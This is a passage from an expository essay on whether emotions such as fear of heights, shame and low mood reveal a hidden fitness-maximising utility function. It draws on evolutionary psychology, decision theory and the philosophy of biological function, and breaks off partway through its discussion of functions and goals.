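# Emotions, drives and the idea of a hidden utility function

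## The claim and the terms it uses

Most people feel some fear at the edge of a cliff. When the fear is strong, their eyes, head and body stiffen and they move cautiously, which *Acrophobia and visual height intolerance* describes as being "scared stiff". *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, a study of mice, states that about 6 per cent of people have acrophobia, a fear of heights severe enough to need treatment, and about 30 per cent have a milder discomfort.

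People often say that fear exists to keep your genes in circulation. Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) put this more carefully in *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, where they write that wariness of heights prevents falls that can maim or kill a person and stop that person's genes from reproducing. People explain hunger, jealousy and parental love in the same way, and some go further and conclude that whoever has the emotion is "really" maximising something, usually reproductive success, without knowing it. In economic terms, the emotion serves a hidden utility function. Whether this is true depends on what it means, and even the claim about heights has at least four meanings, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

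### Four readings of one sentence

Taken as history, the sentence is about ancestors, some of whom were warier at drop-offs than others. The difference was heritable, and the wary ones fell less and left more descendants, so people today have the fear. A trait's *selected function* is the effect that explains why natural selection kept the trait. An effect can be useful without being a selected function. Noses support glasses, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), but only by an accident of their shape. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, insists that the difference in design must also have helped to cause the difference in reproduction, so it is not enough that fearful people had more children. The relevant evidence is therefore whether differences in wariness are heritable, whether wariness prevents falls,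 how well its details are suited to preventing them, and whether other animals that face drop-offs have it too.

Researchers disagree about how fear of heights arises. *Susceptibility to Fear of Heights in Bilateral Vestibulopathy and Other Disorders* treats avoidance of a brink as inborn in human infants and cites experiments on chicks, rats, kittens and goats. Anderson and colleagues answer that infants who have just begun to crawl will plunge off a bed or changing table, and that they start to avoid drop-offs only two to four weeks later. The fear could have a selected function in either case, because selection can favour a mechanism that needs crawling experience to develop, provided nearly every infant gets that experience.

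A theorist can also treat selection as if it were an engineer who scores candidate organisms and keeps the best. The score is then the *design objective*, which is the term *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) uses for the goal that one school of biologists finds behind all social adaptation. No such engineer exists, so the evidence has to show that the model is a good one. In the cliff example, a modeller would use how often people fell, how often the falls killed them and how much food they gave up by keeping away to predict how much fear the engineer would install, and would then measure how much fear people have. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, argues that talk of purpose is justified because it yields testable predictions like this one.

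In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) describe the idea that selection makes organisms look designed to maximise fitness as an approximation, though an "incredibly useful" one. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that other quantities predict changes in gene frequency across a wider range of mathematical models than inclusive fitness does. Biologists still disagree about which quantity organisms look designed to maximise.

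An economist could interpret the sentence without referring to ancestors. The person at the cliff chooses how near to stand, how far to walk for a safer view, and what payment she would accept to move a metre closer. If her choices are consistent, an observer can write down a quantity that she acts as if she were maximising, called her *as-if utility function*. The evidence is a large number of her choices, checked against one another. An observer can do the same with things other than people. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) fitted utilities to the choices that language models made between pairs of described outcomes. But consistent choices don't show that the quantity is fitness. A parachutist who jumps from cliffs every weekend may choose as consistently as someone who stays at home, and the function that fits his choices may give descendants very little weight. To show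 that a person acts as if she were maximising gene copies, an observer would need evidence that she chooses the option that yields more gene copies even when comfort, safety or pleasure favours another.

The remaining and most demanding reading is that something inside the person stands for the survival of her genes and steers her towards it. That would be a *represented goal*, and the natural test is to make the outcome unattainable and see whether the behaviour stops. A woman of seventy with no living relatives has almost no way left to help her genes survive, yet we would still expect her to keep away from the edge.

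Laboratory work on infants suggests the same thing. The visual cliff is a large table with a clear plastic surface. Patterned tiles lie directly beneath the surface on one side and four feet below it on the other, so the infant sees a drop where there is solid support. Anderson and colleagues report that infants come to avoid the deep side as they gain experience, although they can feel that the surface holds. They favor the explanation that crawling teaches infants to sense their own movement from the flow of the visual scene, and that infants feel a loss of balance when this sense falters at an edge. If they are right, a state that represents the infant's own posture, not its genes, steers the infant. Adults may well have the further goal of not falling, and will trust a railing once they have tested it, but that goal doesn't represent genes either.

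The selected function and the represented goal also answer different questions. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about any trait, which Nesse (2018) arranges in a table in *Tinbergen's four questions*: how the trait works, how it develops in the individual, what its evolutionary history is, and how variations in it have influenced fitness. Explaining a trait's influence on fitness does not explain how the trait works.

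### Emotion, mood, drive and valence

An emotion is a coordinated, fairly brief change in body, attention, motivation and feeling in response to a particular cue. When someone feels fear at the cliff edge, for example, their heart speeds up, their attention narrows to the drop, and they want to get away. *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders*, by Nesse and Ellsworth, defines emotions as modes of functioning that natural selection shaped to meet recurring situations. That may be correct, but it would make the selected-function reading true by definition, whereas the plainer wording above leaves it open to evidence.

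A mood lasts longer than an emotion, for days or weeks, and may have no specific cause. Someone who wakes up gloomy every morning in November is in a low mood, while someone who has just read a rejection letter feels an emotion. Nesse and Ellsworth find the distinction useful but not sharp.

A drive is a push towards one kind of behaviour that typically grows as the body runs short of something it needs and fades as the body makes up the shortage. Hunger is the usual example. It can build up with no food in sight, unlike a fear that arises only in response to a cue.

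Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and it is associated with approach or avoidance. Fear at the edge has negative valence, and the relief of stepping back has positive valence. Nesse and Ellsworth look for the origin of this opposition in single-celled organisms. Some of these keep swimming in the same direction while the food around them is denser than it was half a second earlier. Otherwise, they tumble and set off in a new direction.

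### Fitness

Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or a trait to later generations, usually counted in surviving offspring or gene copies. Symons, citing the biologist Alan Grafen, points out that it is not the number of offspring an individual happens to produce. If two equally wary sisters walk below a cliff and a rockfall kills one, the survivor may go on to have four children and the other will have none, but their wariness had the same fitness.

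Relatives complicate the count because they carry copies of the same genes. W. D. Hamilton therefore proposed *inclusive fitness*, which adds up an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness (one half for a full sibling, one eighth for a cousin). Selection favours helping when *rb* is greater than *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the number of expected offspring the recipient gains, and *c* is the number the helper loses. Suppose that someone who pulls another person back from an edge loses 0.2 of an expected child, and the person rescued gains 0.6. Selection then favours rescuing a sibling, for whom *rb* is 0.3, but not a cousin, for whom it is 0.075. So "keeping your genes in circulation" need not mean keeping yourself alive, and a step towards the drop can at times serve even the design objective.

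### Preference and utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. It can exist only if a person's preferences are *complete* and *transitive*. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, she ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. They are transitive if, whenever she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she also likes C at least as much as A. If she ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, no utility function can represent her preferences, because A would need a number higher than itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem that, for a finite list of outcomes, completeness and transitivity are also sufficient.

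A walker can spend an afternoon at a fenced lookout, a café or an unfenced edge, and she prefers them in that order. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 99 and −40, or any other three numbers in descending order. Because only the order carries information, 2 and 1 don't mean that she likes the lookout twice as much as the café.

Ranking outcomes from worst to best is not enough to rank gambles on them. The encyclopedia compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble then looks better.

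Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this by using gambles as the measuring instrument. Give the unfenced edge 0 and the lookout 1. Offer the walker either the café for certain or a lottery between the lookout and the edge, and adjust the chances until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of the lookout, then the café gets 3/4, because

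3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

This sum, each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, is the lottery's *expected utility*. Only the zero point and the unit can still be chosen freely. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives the edge, the café and the lookout utilities of 1, 4 and 5, which describe the same preferences. Squaring the original numbers would keep their order but lower the café to 9/16, below the lottery's 3/4, even though she likes the two equally.

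Many economists hold that preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose, a view known as revealed preference theory. On this view, having a utility function only means choosing as if one were maximizing it. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. A utility function then describes something in the person's mind, though a mind that ranks a café above a cliff edge need not contain a utility value such as 3/4.

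### Agents, rewards and policies

In decision theory, an agent is an entity that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Biologists and computer scientists often use the word for anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them, including rats, bacteria and robot vacuum cleaners. This wider use makes it easy to credit an agent with aims it may not have. The philosopher Samir Okasha, according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, holds that talk of agents works in biology only where the organism has a unity of purpose and that purpose is to enhance fitness.

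A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, and an agent learns from those numbers. An engineer might give a cleaning robot one point for each patch of floor it cleans and take away fifty when it falls down the stairs. People have no such written rule, so any reward function attributed to them is a scientist's hypothesis about how they learn.

A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The robot's policy might be to reverse when its sensor detects a drop, return to the charger when the battery runs low, and otherwise keep sweeping. Training uses the rewards to shape the policy, but the finished policy need not contain them. The robot may back away from the stairs every time without having any internal representation of a fall or of the minus fifty reward for falling.

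### Three senses of "hidden"

A quantity can be hidden in the sense that it is *unknown to the agent*, meaning that it affects her but she cannot report it. Fear of heights is not hidden in this way. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* found that the skin's electrical response to pictures of heights was closely related to the fear people reported, but the response to pictures of venomous snakes was not. The processing behind the fear is a better candidate. Few people at a cliff edge know that their visual system is estimating their own movement from the scene around them. Experimenters can show that it does this by moving the walls of a room, which makes a standing thirteen-month-old infant fall over.

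A utility function can also be hidden in the sense of being *unstated by its maker*. The robot's engineer wanted a clean and undamaged house but wrote a rule about patches and stairs that didn't mention the vase. The full objective is in the engineer's head, and someone could ask about it. Natural selection had no wishes to leave unstated, so this sense applies to people only if we pretend that selection was an engineer.

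The quantity may also be absent from the agent and present only in the observer's model. A second reference article titled *Decision Theory* states that a rational agent acts as if she maximises expected utility, but need not see herself as doing so or even have the concept. The biologist Ernst Mayr took a similar view of a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch for the south one August night. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* recounts his explanation that the bird migrated because ancestors with the same heritable behaviour had reproduced. Mayr saw no need to credit the bird with the goal of reproducing.

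People who claim that we secretly maximise our fitness tend to rely on evidence about our ancestors. That evidence is compatible with nothing in the agent representing fitness at all, yet they describe fitness as merely unknown to her. Nesse and Ellsworth, for example, hold that jealousy tends to increase reproductive success even though it may harm the interests of the person who feels it. This helps explain why jealousy is common. To show that a jealous husband also has an unacknowledged wish for more descendants, one would have to find a state in him that represents descendants and show that his behaviour depends on it.

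## Emotions as adaptations

A biologist who claims that jealousy has a selected function has to show that it is an *adaptation*, a trait that natural selection built because it solved a recurring problem in ancestral life. Later evolutionary psychologists have built on the version of the claim that emotions are adaptations that Tooby and Cosmides gave in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). They start from a coordination problem. A person can forage, court, sleep, digest a meal, watch a rival or run for her life, and several of these activities interfere with each other. On their account, an emotion is a *mode of operation* that sets attention, perception, memory, goals and physiology together for one kind of recurring situation.

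### Fear of predators, part by part

Suppose a woman walking home at dusk hears something move in the grass. She can't directly observe whether a predator is hunting her, so she has to rely on cues. For Tooby and Cosmides, a good cue is one that people can reliably detect and that reliably predicts something they can't detect. Darkness doesn't harm the woman, but it predicts that she would notice an ambush too late. Other cues don't depend on how the danger looks. If other people shriek and flee from an animal, it is probably dangerous, even if she has never seen one like it.

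Some mechanisms in her must detect these cues, and others must use them to estimate how likely it is that a predator is there. She may also be hungry, so something has to rank the two situations. Hunger can coexist with boredom, but nobody can feed and escape at once. If escape takes priority, an internal signal goes out to every relevant mechanism, and each responds according to its own rule.

In *Adaptationism Carves Emotions at Their Functional Joints*, Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby (2017) work out what the signal should change. The part of visual attention that tracks animals becomes more active, while the parts that detect angry strangers or attractive partners become inactive. Her hearing thresholds shift, making her readier to tell wind in the grass from a stalking lion. She begins to classify the places around her as safe or dangerous and to look for a way out. She recalls what she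 knows about dangerous animals. Cortisol helps to release glucose, and her body prepares to run or, failing that, to fight. The processes that would have made her court, forage or fall asleep shut down. Tooby and Cosmides add that perception itself may change, so that someone who has just heard rustling sees a man with a knife where others would see a shadow.

Much of this is prediction, and researchers have tested some parts better than others. The explanation of the frightened face has evidence behind it. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the Functions of Emotions and Their Expressions*, Al-Shawaf and colleagues cite a study that found wide eyes take in more of the periphery.

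The account also changes what counts as one emotion. English speakers use "fear" both for what they feel near a lion and for what they feel when a close friend is drifting away. Sznycer and colleagues suspect that these are two emotions. Someone about to lose a friend needs to read her friend's mood, listen to gossip about whom the friend has been seeing, recall favours done and left undone, and feel like helping. She doesn't need to scan for escape routes, as she would near a lion. If both threats put the mind into the same configuration, Sznycer and colleagues would call it one emotion with two triggers. They also count feeling ill as an emotion, because it slows movement, lowers libido and diverts glucose to the immune system. Al-Shawaf and colleagues include hunger and pain on the same grounds. So the distinction between emotions and drives does not matter much to adaptationists, though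 it is useful for describing how the states behave.

### Why most alarms can be false

The mechanism that decides whether a predator is present will sometimes get it wrong, and the two possible mistakes do not cost the same. Suppose that running away costs 200 units of energy, and that staying put costs 20,000 if the predator is real. Write *p* for the probability that it is real. Staying then costs *p* × 20,000 on average, and running costs 200 whether or not anything is there. Running is cheaper whenever

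*p* × 20,000 > 200, or *p* > 0.01.

A system tuned to these figures will therefore set off panic whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. If a rustle means a predator one time in fifty, a person who runs from a hundred rustles loses 20,000 units, while a person who ignores them all meets two predators on average and loses 40,000. Running is the better policy, even though about 98 of the hundred flights are unnecessary.

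This is called the smoke detector principle because people accept a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast so that it will also go off in every fire. In Nesse and Ellsworth's example, a false alarm uses 200 kilocalories and ten minutes, while a missed predator does damage equivalent to 200,000 kilocalories. Panic is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000, and they conclude that 999 of every 1,000 panics will be false alarms. That proportion holds only for cues exactly at the threshold. A snarl at close range also sets off panic and is seldom a false alarm, so the overall share of false alarms depends on how many of the cues are faint. In the example with the smaller losses, suppose that 90 of a person's 100 flights follow rustles that mean a predator one time in fifty, and the other ten follow glimpses that mean a predator half the time. About 93 of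 the 100 flights would still be needless.

Tooby and Cosmides had made the same point about a tree that might hide a predator. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure the tree is empty should usually walk round it, because the calories she saves by a short cut are worth so little compared with her life. She doesn't have to do this calculation in either version, because selection would favour any mechanism that fired at roughly the right point, including a crude reflex.

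The calculation assumes that running always works. If it saves her only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2 per cent. More importantly, the principle shows that a high rate of false alarms doesn't prove a fault, but it doesn't show that people are as anxious as they should be, because an overanxious system would also produce mostly false alarms. To tell the two apart, someone would have to measure how much people lose through alarms and misses, and the figures in the examples are invented. Nesse and Ellsworth suggest studying people with unusually little anxiety, whom clinics rarely see because they do not complain. They expect such people to suffer harm like that suffered by people who cannot feel pain, almost all of whom die by early adulthood. But Nesse concedes in *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research* that data showing the usefulness of anxiety are limited.

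### From function to mechanism

Critics of evolutionary psychology often call hypotheses like these just-so stories, because behaviour leaves no fossils and nobody can go back and watch it. Al-Shawaf and colleagues reply that researchers can test a claim about why an emotion evolved by checking its predictions about how the emotion works now. Biologists call questions about why a trait exists *ultimate* and questions about how it works *proximate*.

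Al-Shawaf and colleagues use disgust as their example. If one function of disgust is to keep people away from disease, then it should occur in every culture and respond more strongly to things that carry infection. It should be weaker when the source is one's own child, who needs care. It should also err on the side of caution, as the smoke detector principle implies, and make people less sociable for a while. They report that experiments have confirmed all of these predictions.

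They also distinguish five levels at which people talk about what an emotional expression is for. At the broadest level, it promotes the inclusive fitness of whoever makes it. One level down, expressions in general inform others about the state of the person or of the world. The disgusted face in particular warns others of disease. The wrinkled nose, one part of that face, reduces the amount of air, and so of pathogens, that the person breathes in. Finally, a parent may exaggerate the whole expression to teach a toddler what to avoid.

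The saying that fear exists to keep your genes in circulation belongs to the broadest of these levels. It is equally true of haemoglobin and sweat glands, so we learn nothing specific about fear from it. The claims that a laboratory can test are at narrower levels.

Al-Shawaf and colleagues acknowledge that several designs could serve the same function, so a failed prediction may rule out one mechanism without ruling out the proposed function. A successful prediction can also be weak evidence, because a person with no special mechanism for disgust could learn to avoid rotten meat after a few bouts of food poisoning. Predictions are stronger evidence when a rival theory makes a different one, which makes the work on shame a better test.

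### What shame tracks

Many psychologists have held that shame comes from judging oneself badly, for example when a person blames a failure on a lasting flaw in her character. Sznycer and colleagues propose that shame evolved as a defence against *devaluation*, in which other people think less of a person and give her welfare less weight in their decisions.

A defence of this kind has to work before the damage happens. *The evolution of shame and its display* argues that it needs an accurate estimate of how much others would devalue a given act, weighted by the chance that they find out. The theory is that the twinge of shame a person feels on imagining the act is this estimate. Suppose a man is tempted to steal a colleague's lunch that is worth 5 to him, and discovery would lose him 50 in goodwill. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 10, and he should leave the lunch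 alone. With a 5 per cent chance, it is 2.5, and on this narrow reckoning he should eat it. If he felt too little shame, he would lose more in standing than he gained by stealing, and if he felt too much, he would give up things that nobody minds.

If so, the shame people feel when they imagine doing or being something should rise and fall with how badly others would think of them for it. Sznycer and colleagues tested this with participants in the United States, India and Israel. Their list of acts and traits ranged from the trivial, such as missing the target in a throwing game, to the serious, such as being caught cheating on a spouse. Some participants rated how negatively they would view another person in each case. Others imagined themselves in each case and rated how ashamed they would be. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings item by item.

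The ratings matched closely. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, which reviews these studies, reports that the more American participants devalued someone for an act, the more shame other Americans expected to feel over it. It also reports that the same American devaluation ratings predicted the shame of Indians and Israelis. Later work found the same pattern in traditional small-scale societies. Sznycer and colleagues report that anxiety and sadness did not track devaluation, although both are unpleasant and often accompany shame.

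The study's design and results count against several other explanations. Different people supplied the two sets of ratings, so the match can't come from participants trying to keep their own answers consistent. If participants had only been reporting how bad they would feel in general, ratings of anxiety and sadness should have matched the other set as closely as ratings of shame did. And if each society taught its own list of shameful acts, with little overlap, Americans' judgements should have predicted Indians' shame poorly.

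The design provides weaker evidence against the older theory of self-judgement. Someone who thinks theft contemptible will look down on thieves and would look down on herself for stealing, so the two theories predict much the same ratings. To separate them, researchers have to find cases where a person's view of herself differs from other people's view of her. Al-Shawaf and colleagues cite two such results. People feel shame when they expect others to devalue them, even if they have done nothing wrong. And in a 2024 study by Landers, Sznycer and Durkee in two very different cultures, other people's assessments predicted shame substantially better than self-assessments did.

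The participants only imagined their misdeeds, and people may be poor judges of how they would feel. The acts also differed enormously in how disgraceful they were, as *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* itself notes of the earlier work, so even a very coarse mechanism could tell a bad throw from adultery. A child who notices what gets people shunned might also learn to feel shame in the right proportions without any mechanism specific to shame. An adaptationist can answer that selection may well have favoured a mechanism that learns local values, just as it may have favoured a fear of heights that develops only with experience of crawling. Still, the studies are better evidence of what shame tracks than of how people came to have it.

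The theory also explains many things psychologists already knew about shame. Ashamed people hide what they did, withdraw, try to appease others and become more cooperative. Their levels of cortisol and of inflammatory proteins that help fight infection also rise, which would be useful to someone about to lose protection or be attacked. Most of these findings predate the theory, so they support it less than a confirmed new prediction would. Sznycer and colleagues made a few predictions that nobody had tested at the time. Strong, attractive or well-established people should be less prone to shame, because they have less to fear if others think less of them, and a formidable audience should produce more shame than a weak one.

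### Could emotions be by-products?

A sceptic might accept that shame tracks devaluation and still doubt that selection favoured it. Some traits spread only because they are linked to others that selection favoured. Adaptationists accept this about parts of emotions. Sznycer and colleagues note that a thumping heart feels much the same in anger, fear and lust, and they treat the feeling as a side effect of the bodily changes. The sceptic asks why the rest of the emotion could not be a side effect too.

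The suggestion is somewhat plausible for grief. Selection could have favoured strong attachment to a partner or child because it kept people close and caring, and grief could simply be a consequence of that attachment when the other person dies. But Al-Shawaf and colleagues tentatively suggest that grief has functions of its own, such as helping the bereaved to cope, to go over possible mistakes and to avoid future losses. Nesse and Ellsworth make a similar case for sadness, which may drive a person to search for what she has lost, find a replacement, and avoid whatever led to the loss. These are reasonable guesses, but they don't include predictions of how much people should grieve, over whom, or for how long, so it is hard to see what would count against them.

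The general answer to the sceptic is what the biologist George Williams called *special design*. A trait is probably an adaptation if its details fit a problem so well that they are unlikely to have arisen by chance or as a side effect of something else. Sznycer and colleagues describe a study of siblings that shows how demanding this standard can be. Siblings are good people to help but bad sexual partners, so a well-designed mechanism would estimate who is a sibling and use that estimate to guide both helping and sexual aversion. The study found two cues that affect both. One, available only to older siblings, is having lived with your mother when she gave birth to and looked after the other child. The other is the number of years you lived together as children. The stronger the cues, the more disgust people felt at the thought of sex with the sibling, and the more willing they were to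 help. This was true even of people who knew they were not genetically related to the sibling.

Anyone who thinks disgust at incest is merely a by-product of moral teaching has to explain why it varies with how long two people have lived together, even when they know whether they are related, and why their generosity toward each other does too. There is no comparable evidence against the view that grief is a by-product, so the by-product objection has to be judged separately for each emotion.

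Evidence that an emotion benefits people does not show that it evolved to provide that benefit. In experiments on expressive writing, researchers randomly assign people to write in several short sessions about either a traumatic experience or something neutral. The trauma group later shows better mood and immune function. Al-Shawaf and colleagues warn that these may be benefits rather than functions, and the caution seems right, since people felt emotions long before anyone could write about them.

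### The missing brain signature

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has argued that fear does not leave a distinct mark on a brain scan, as one might expect if it were a distinct mode of operation. She has also argued that words like "fear" and "anger" do not pick out natural kinds, meaning classes whose members share an underlying mechanism. In a 2012 meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues found little evidence that particular brain regions are consistently and specifically associated with particular emotion categories. Nesse, who has no doubt that selection shaped the emotions, agrees that the hope of defining them by their neural correlates was unfounded.

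Sznycer and colleagues answer a parallel argument from the psychologist Agnes Moors, who bases her case on words, faces, feelings and behaviour instead of brain scans. They reply that she is looking for uniformity in the wrong place, and compare emotion with colour vision. Grass reflects very different light at noon and at sunset, yet people see it as green both times because the visual system corrects for the illumination. The regularity is in that computation and could not be found in a list of wavelengths. Similarly, they expect everyone to have the same emotional mechanisms but not to show the same behaviour, since a mechanism that ignored circumstances would be useless. A woman caught doing something disreputable may do best to look ashamed, but if she is still alone and hears people coming, the same expression would give her away.

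They also expect emotions to differ between people in predictable ways. On their theory, anger is a way of bargaining for better treatment, and a person who can do more harm has more bargaining power. They predicted, and found, that men with greater upper-body strength anger more easily, feel entitled to better treatment and get their way more often in conflicts. Strong men could also have learned from experience that getting angry works, so the result supports the bargaining theory more than it supports the claim that natural selection produced this pattern.

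The reply can be extended to brain scans. If "fear" covers two or more systems, a meta-analysis that pools every study of "fear" will blur them together. And if several emotions adjust the same mechanisms for attention, memory and movement, they should activate much the same regions and differ in the pattern of activity across them. On this view, the failure to find a region for fear is evidence against the idea that each emotion has its own organ in the brain, but adaptationism doesn't depend on that idea.

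This makes the theory harder to refute. Sznycer and colleagues do not require an emotion to have a fixed expression, a characteristic feeling or a typical behaviour. If it also needs no consistent brain region, little evidence could show that it is absent. Testing the theory therefore depends on specifying the mechanism's inputs and outputs in advance, as they did for shame. For emotions that nobody has specified in this way, the reply shows only that the theory might be true.

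Moors would instead replace the emotions with a single "goal-directed mechanism", which weighs the value of each possible outcome by how likely an action is to bring it about, and then prompts the action with the highest utility. On her view, fleeing feels urgent because staying safe ranks high among a person's goals. A frightened person would then have something quite like a utility function, though it would be defined over the person's own goals and not over their genes. Sznycer and colleagues object that cognitive scientists have found no utility maximiser that works across every domain. They add that guilt and gratitude do not choose between actions. When someone does you an unexpected kindness, gratitude raises the weight you give to that person's welfare, and the new weight then affects many later decisions. Moors could answer that her mechanism makes those later decisions, but she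 would still need something else to set the weights.

### Tacit creationism

Nesse argues that many scientists, including his fellow evolutionists, study the emotions as if someone had designed them, though few believe that a god did. He calls this *tacit creationism*. An engineer gives each part of a machine a job, draws a blueprint and tries to make identical copies. A species, however, has no single correct genome. Most parts of a body do several jobs, most jobs involve several parts, and the connections are too tangled for a simple diagram to be accurate.

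Nesse argues that researchers who overlook this look for things that don't exist, above all a definite list of emotions. Rival proposals have put the number of basic emotions at two, four, six, seven, eight and thirteen. He thinks emotions are more like styles of music. Blues, jazz and rock have clear examples and a shared ancestry, but no sharp borders. Nesse and Ellsworth had earlier explained the overlap between emotions by the overlap between situations. Meeting a snake and meeting a bear are different but similar problems, and the best responses to them overlap. If emotions correspond to situations, they will overlap too, and each emotion will have many functions that it shares with other emotions. Nesse and Ellsworth therefore consider their view compatible with Barrett's, in which emotions spread over a continuous space without sharp divisions.

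The charge applies less to Tooby, Cosmides and Sznycer than their vocabulary suggests. They write of emotions that selection "engineered" and of carving them at their joints, but Tooby and Cosmides also warn at length against mistaking metaphors of purpose for facts. Sznycer and colleagues deny that emotions share a uniform architecture, and they consider it pointless to argue about which systems deserve the name. The engineering language has also been useful, since they arrived at the shame experiments by asking what a good defence against devaluation would need. The remaining disagreement is about how sharply emotions differ from one another. The shame studies give Sznycer and colleagues some support on this point, because shame tracked devaluation while sadness and anxiety did not.

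Nesse is more convincing on coordination. When a driver switches a car to its economy setting, all the adjustments happen together every time. In people, the racing heart, the behaviour and the feeling often occur without one another, and sometimes a person shows other signs of an emotion without feeling it. Nesse allows that some of this variation may be fine tuning. Low mood after the loss of a friend or partner tends to bring crying and a wish for company, while low mood after a failure tends to bring guilt, rumination and fatigue, and each set of symptoms might suit its cause. He adds that nobody has shown this yet. Some of the variation may have no function.

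People also differ in how strongly they startle, and Nesse and Ellsworth report that genetic differences account for about half of this variation. If one level had clearly been best, selection should have removed most of the variation, so they infer that a wide range of emotional tendencies led to about the same fitness. A threshold of 1 per cent is then the middle of a broad range in which most people did well enough, and someone who startles at half that probability does not necessarily have anything wrong with her.

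Comparing emotions to machines is most misleading about who benefits. Nesse points out that selection favours whatever passes on genes, and that health and long life are common side effects, so a well-designed emotion need not serve the person who has it in the way a car serves its driver. Young men in modern societies die at about three times the rate of young women, and he attributes this to selection that favoured competitive drive over caution and the capacity to heal. He says much the same of the striving for status that takes up so many lives, which often seems to improve people's chances of reproducing while making them much less happy.

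## Why an evolved function is not yet a goal or a reason

Suppose a man has felt low for three months, ever since his business failed. A friend tells him that low mood evolved to make people give up hopeless projects. Deep down, she says, he is protecting his chances of leaving descendants, so he has good reason to let the mood run its course and none to treat it. Her advice needs four premises:

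1. Natural selection favoured low mood because it raised fitness.
2. A trait is for whatever selection favoured it for doing.
3. A person with the trait is aiming at whatever the trait is for.
4. What a person is really aiming at gives that person reasons to act.

The friend starts with a claim about ancestors and ends with a claim about what the man should do. She changes the subject three times in between, and evidence for one premise is not evidence for the next.

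### What selection favoured

Researchers have much better evidence that selection favoured shame than that it favoured grief, and low mood is closer to grief in this respect. Even if the friend is right that low mood is an adaptation, it doesn't follow that selection favoured this man's three months of gloom. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish an adaptation from its results, using the example of a cleaner fish that typically starts life as a female and turns male only when it becomes the largest fish in its group. The adaptation is the rule that makes a fish's sex depend on its size relative to the others, and being male or female is a result of that rule.

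In the man's case, selection might have favoured a rule that turns certain setbacks into low mood. Such a rule could have raised fitness on average among foragers and still not help someone whose café has closed. The first premise may well be true of the rule, but the friend has no evidence that it is true of this episode of low mood.

### What a trait is for

The philosopher Larry Wright's paper *Functions* (1973) is the standard starting point for the second premise. On his account, the function of a thing is to do Z if the thing is there because it does Z and Z results from its being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because of the noise, so pumping is the function and thumping is a side effect.

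Christopher Boorse found a counterexample to Wright's definition. A scientist notices a leak in a hose that carries chlorine gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. On Wright's definition, releasing gas is therefore the leak's function, which is absurd. Ruth Millikan's account, published in 1984, avoids this by requiring a history of copying, which the leak lacks. A heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and their pumping helps explain why organisms kept producing hearts. Her account also explains how something can fail at its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

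One objection to Millikan's account is that it makes function depend entirely on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. If the copy met a bear, it would tremble and run as he would, but on her account its fear would have no function. Millikan accepts this consequence, though many philosophers find it hard to believe. Others object that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in 1628, more than two centuries before anyone had a theory of natural selection. This objection is weaker, because people can recognise something without knowing what makes it what it is, as they recognised water long before they knew its chemistry.

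Robert Cummins offered a rival account in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that ignores history. He held that a part's function is its contribution to whichever ability of a larger system we want to explain. If we want to explain how the body circulates oxygen, the heart's function is to pump. If we want to explain how a doctor can diagnose a faulty valve with a stethoscope, the thumping has a function too. The man's low mood will then have different functions in different explanations. It may help to explain how he saves energy, or how his sister could tell that he needed help. Anyone who uses "function" this way will reject the second premise, because what a trait is for depends on what we want to explain and need not involve selection.

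Biologists need both notions, and the friend can use Wright's and Millikan's, which makes her second premise close to a definition. Even so, that premise doesn't single out descendants as what low mood is for. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a trait's effects form a chain, and that choosing one of them as the function is partly a matter of convention. If low mood made people try less hard, and this saved energy, which kept them alive to have more children, then every link in the chain contributed to fitness, and the friend could just as well have said that low mood is for making him rest.

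### Functions without aims

The third premise fails for any trait that can't have a goal. Okasha notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Behaviour is a better candidate for having a goal, but its goal can still differ from its function. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experimenters can use artificial lights to show that the plankton follow light intensity, so if the movement has a goal, it is to keep the light constant. Wright thought its function was to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that a behaviour can have a goal and a different, correlated function.

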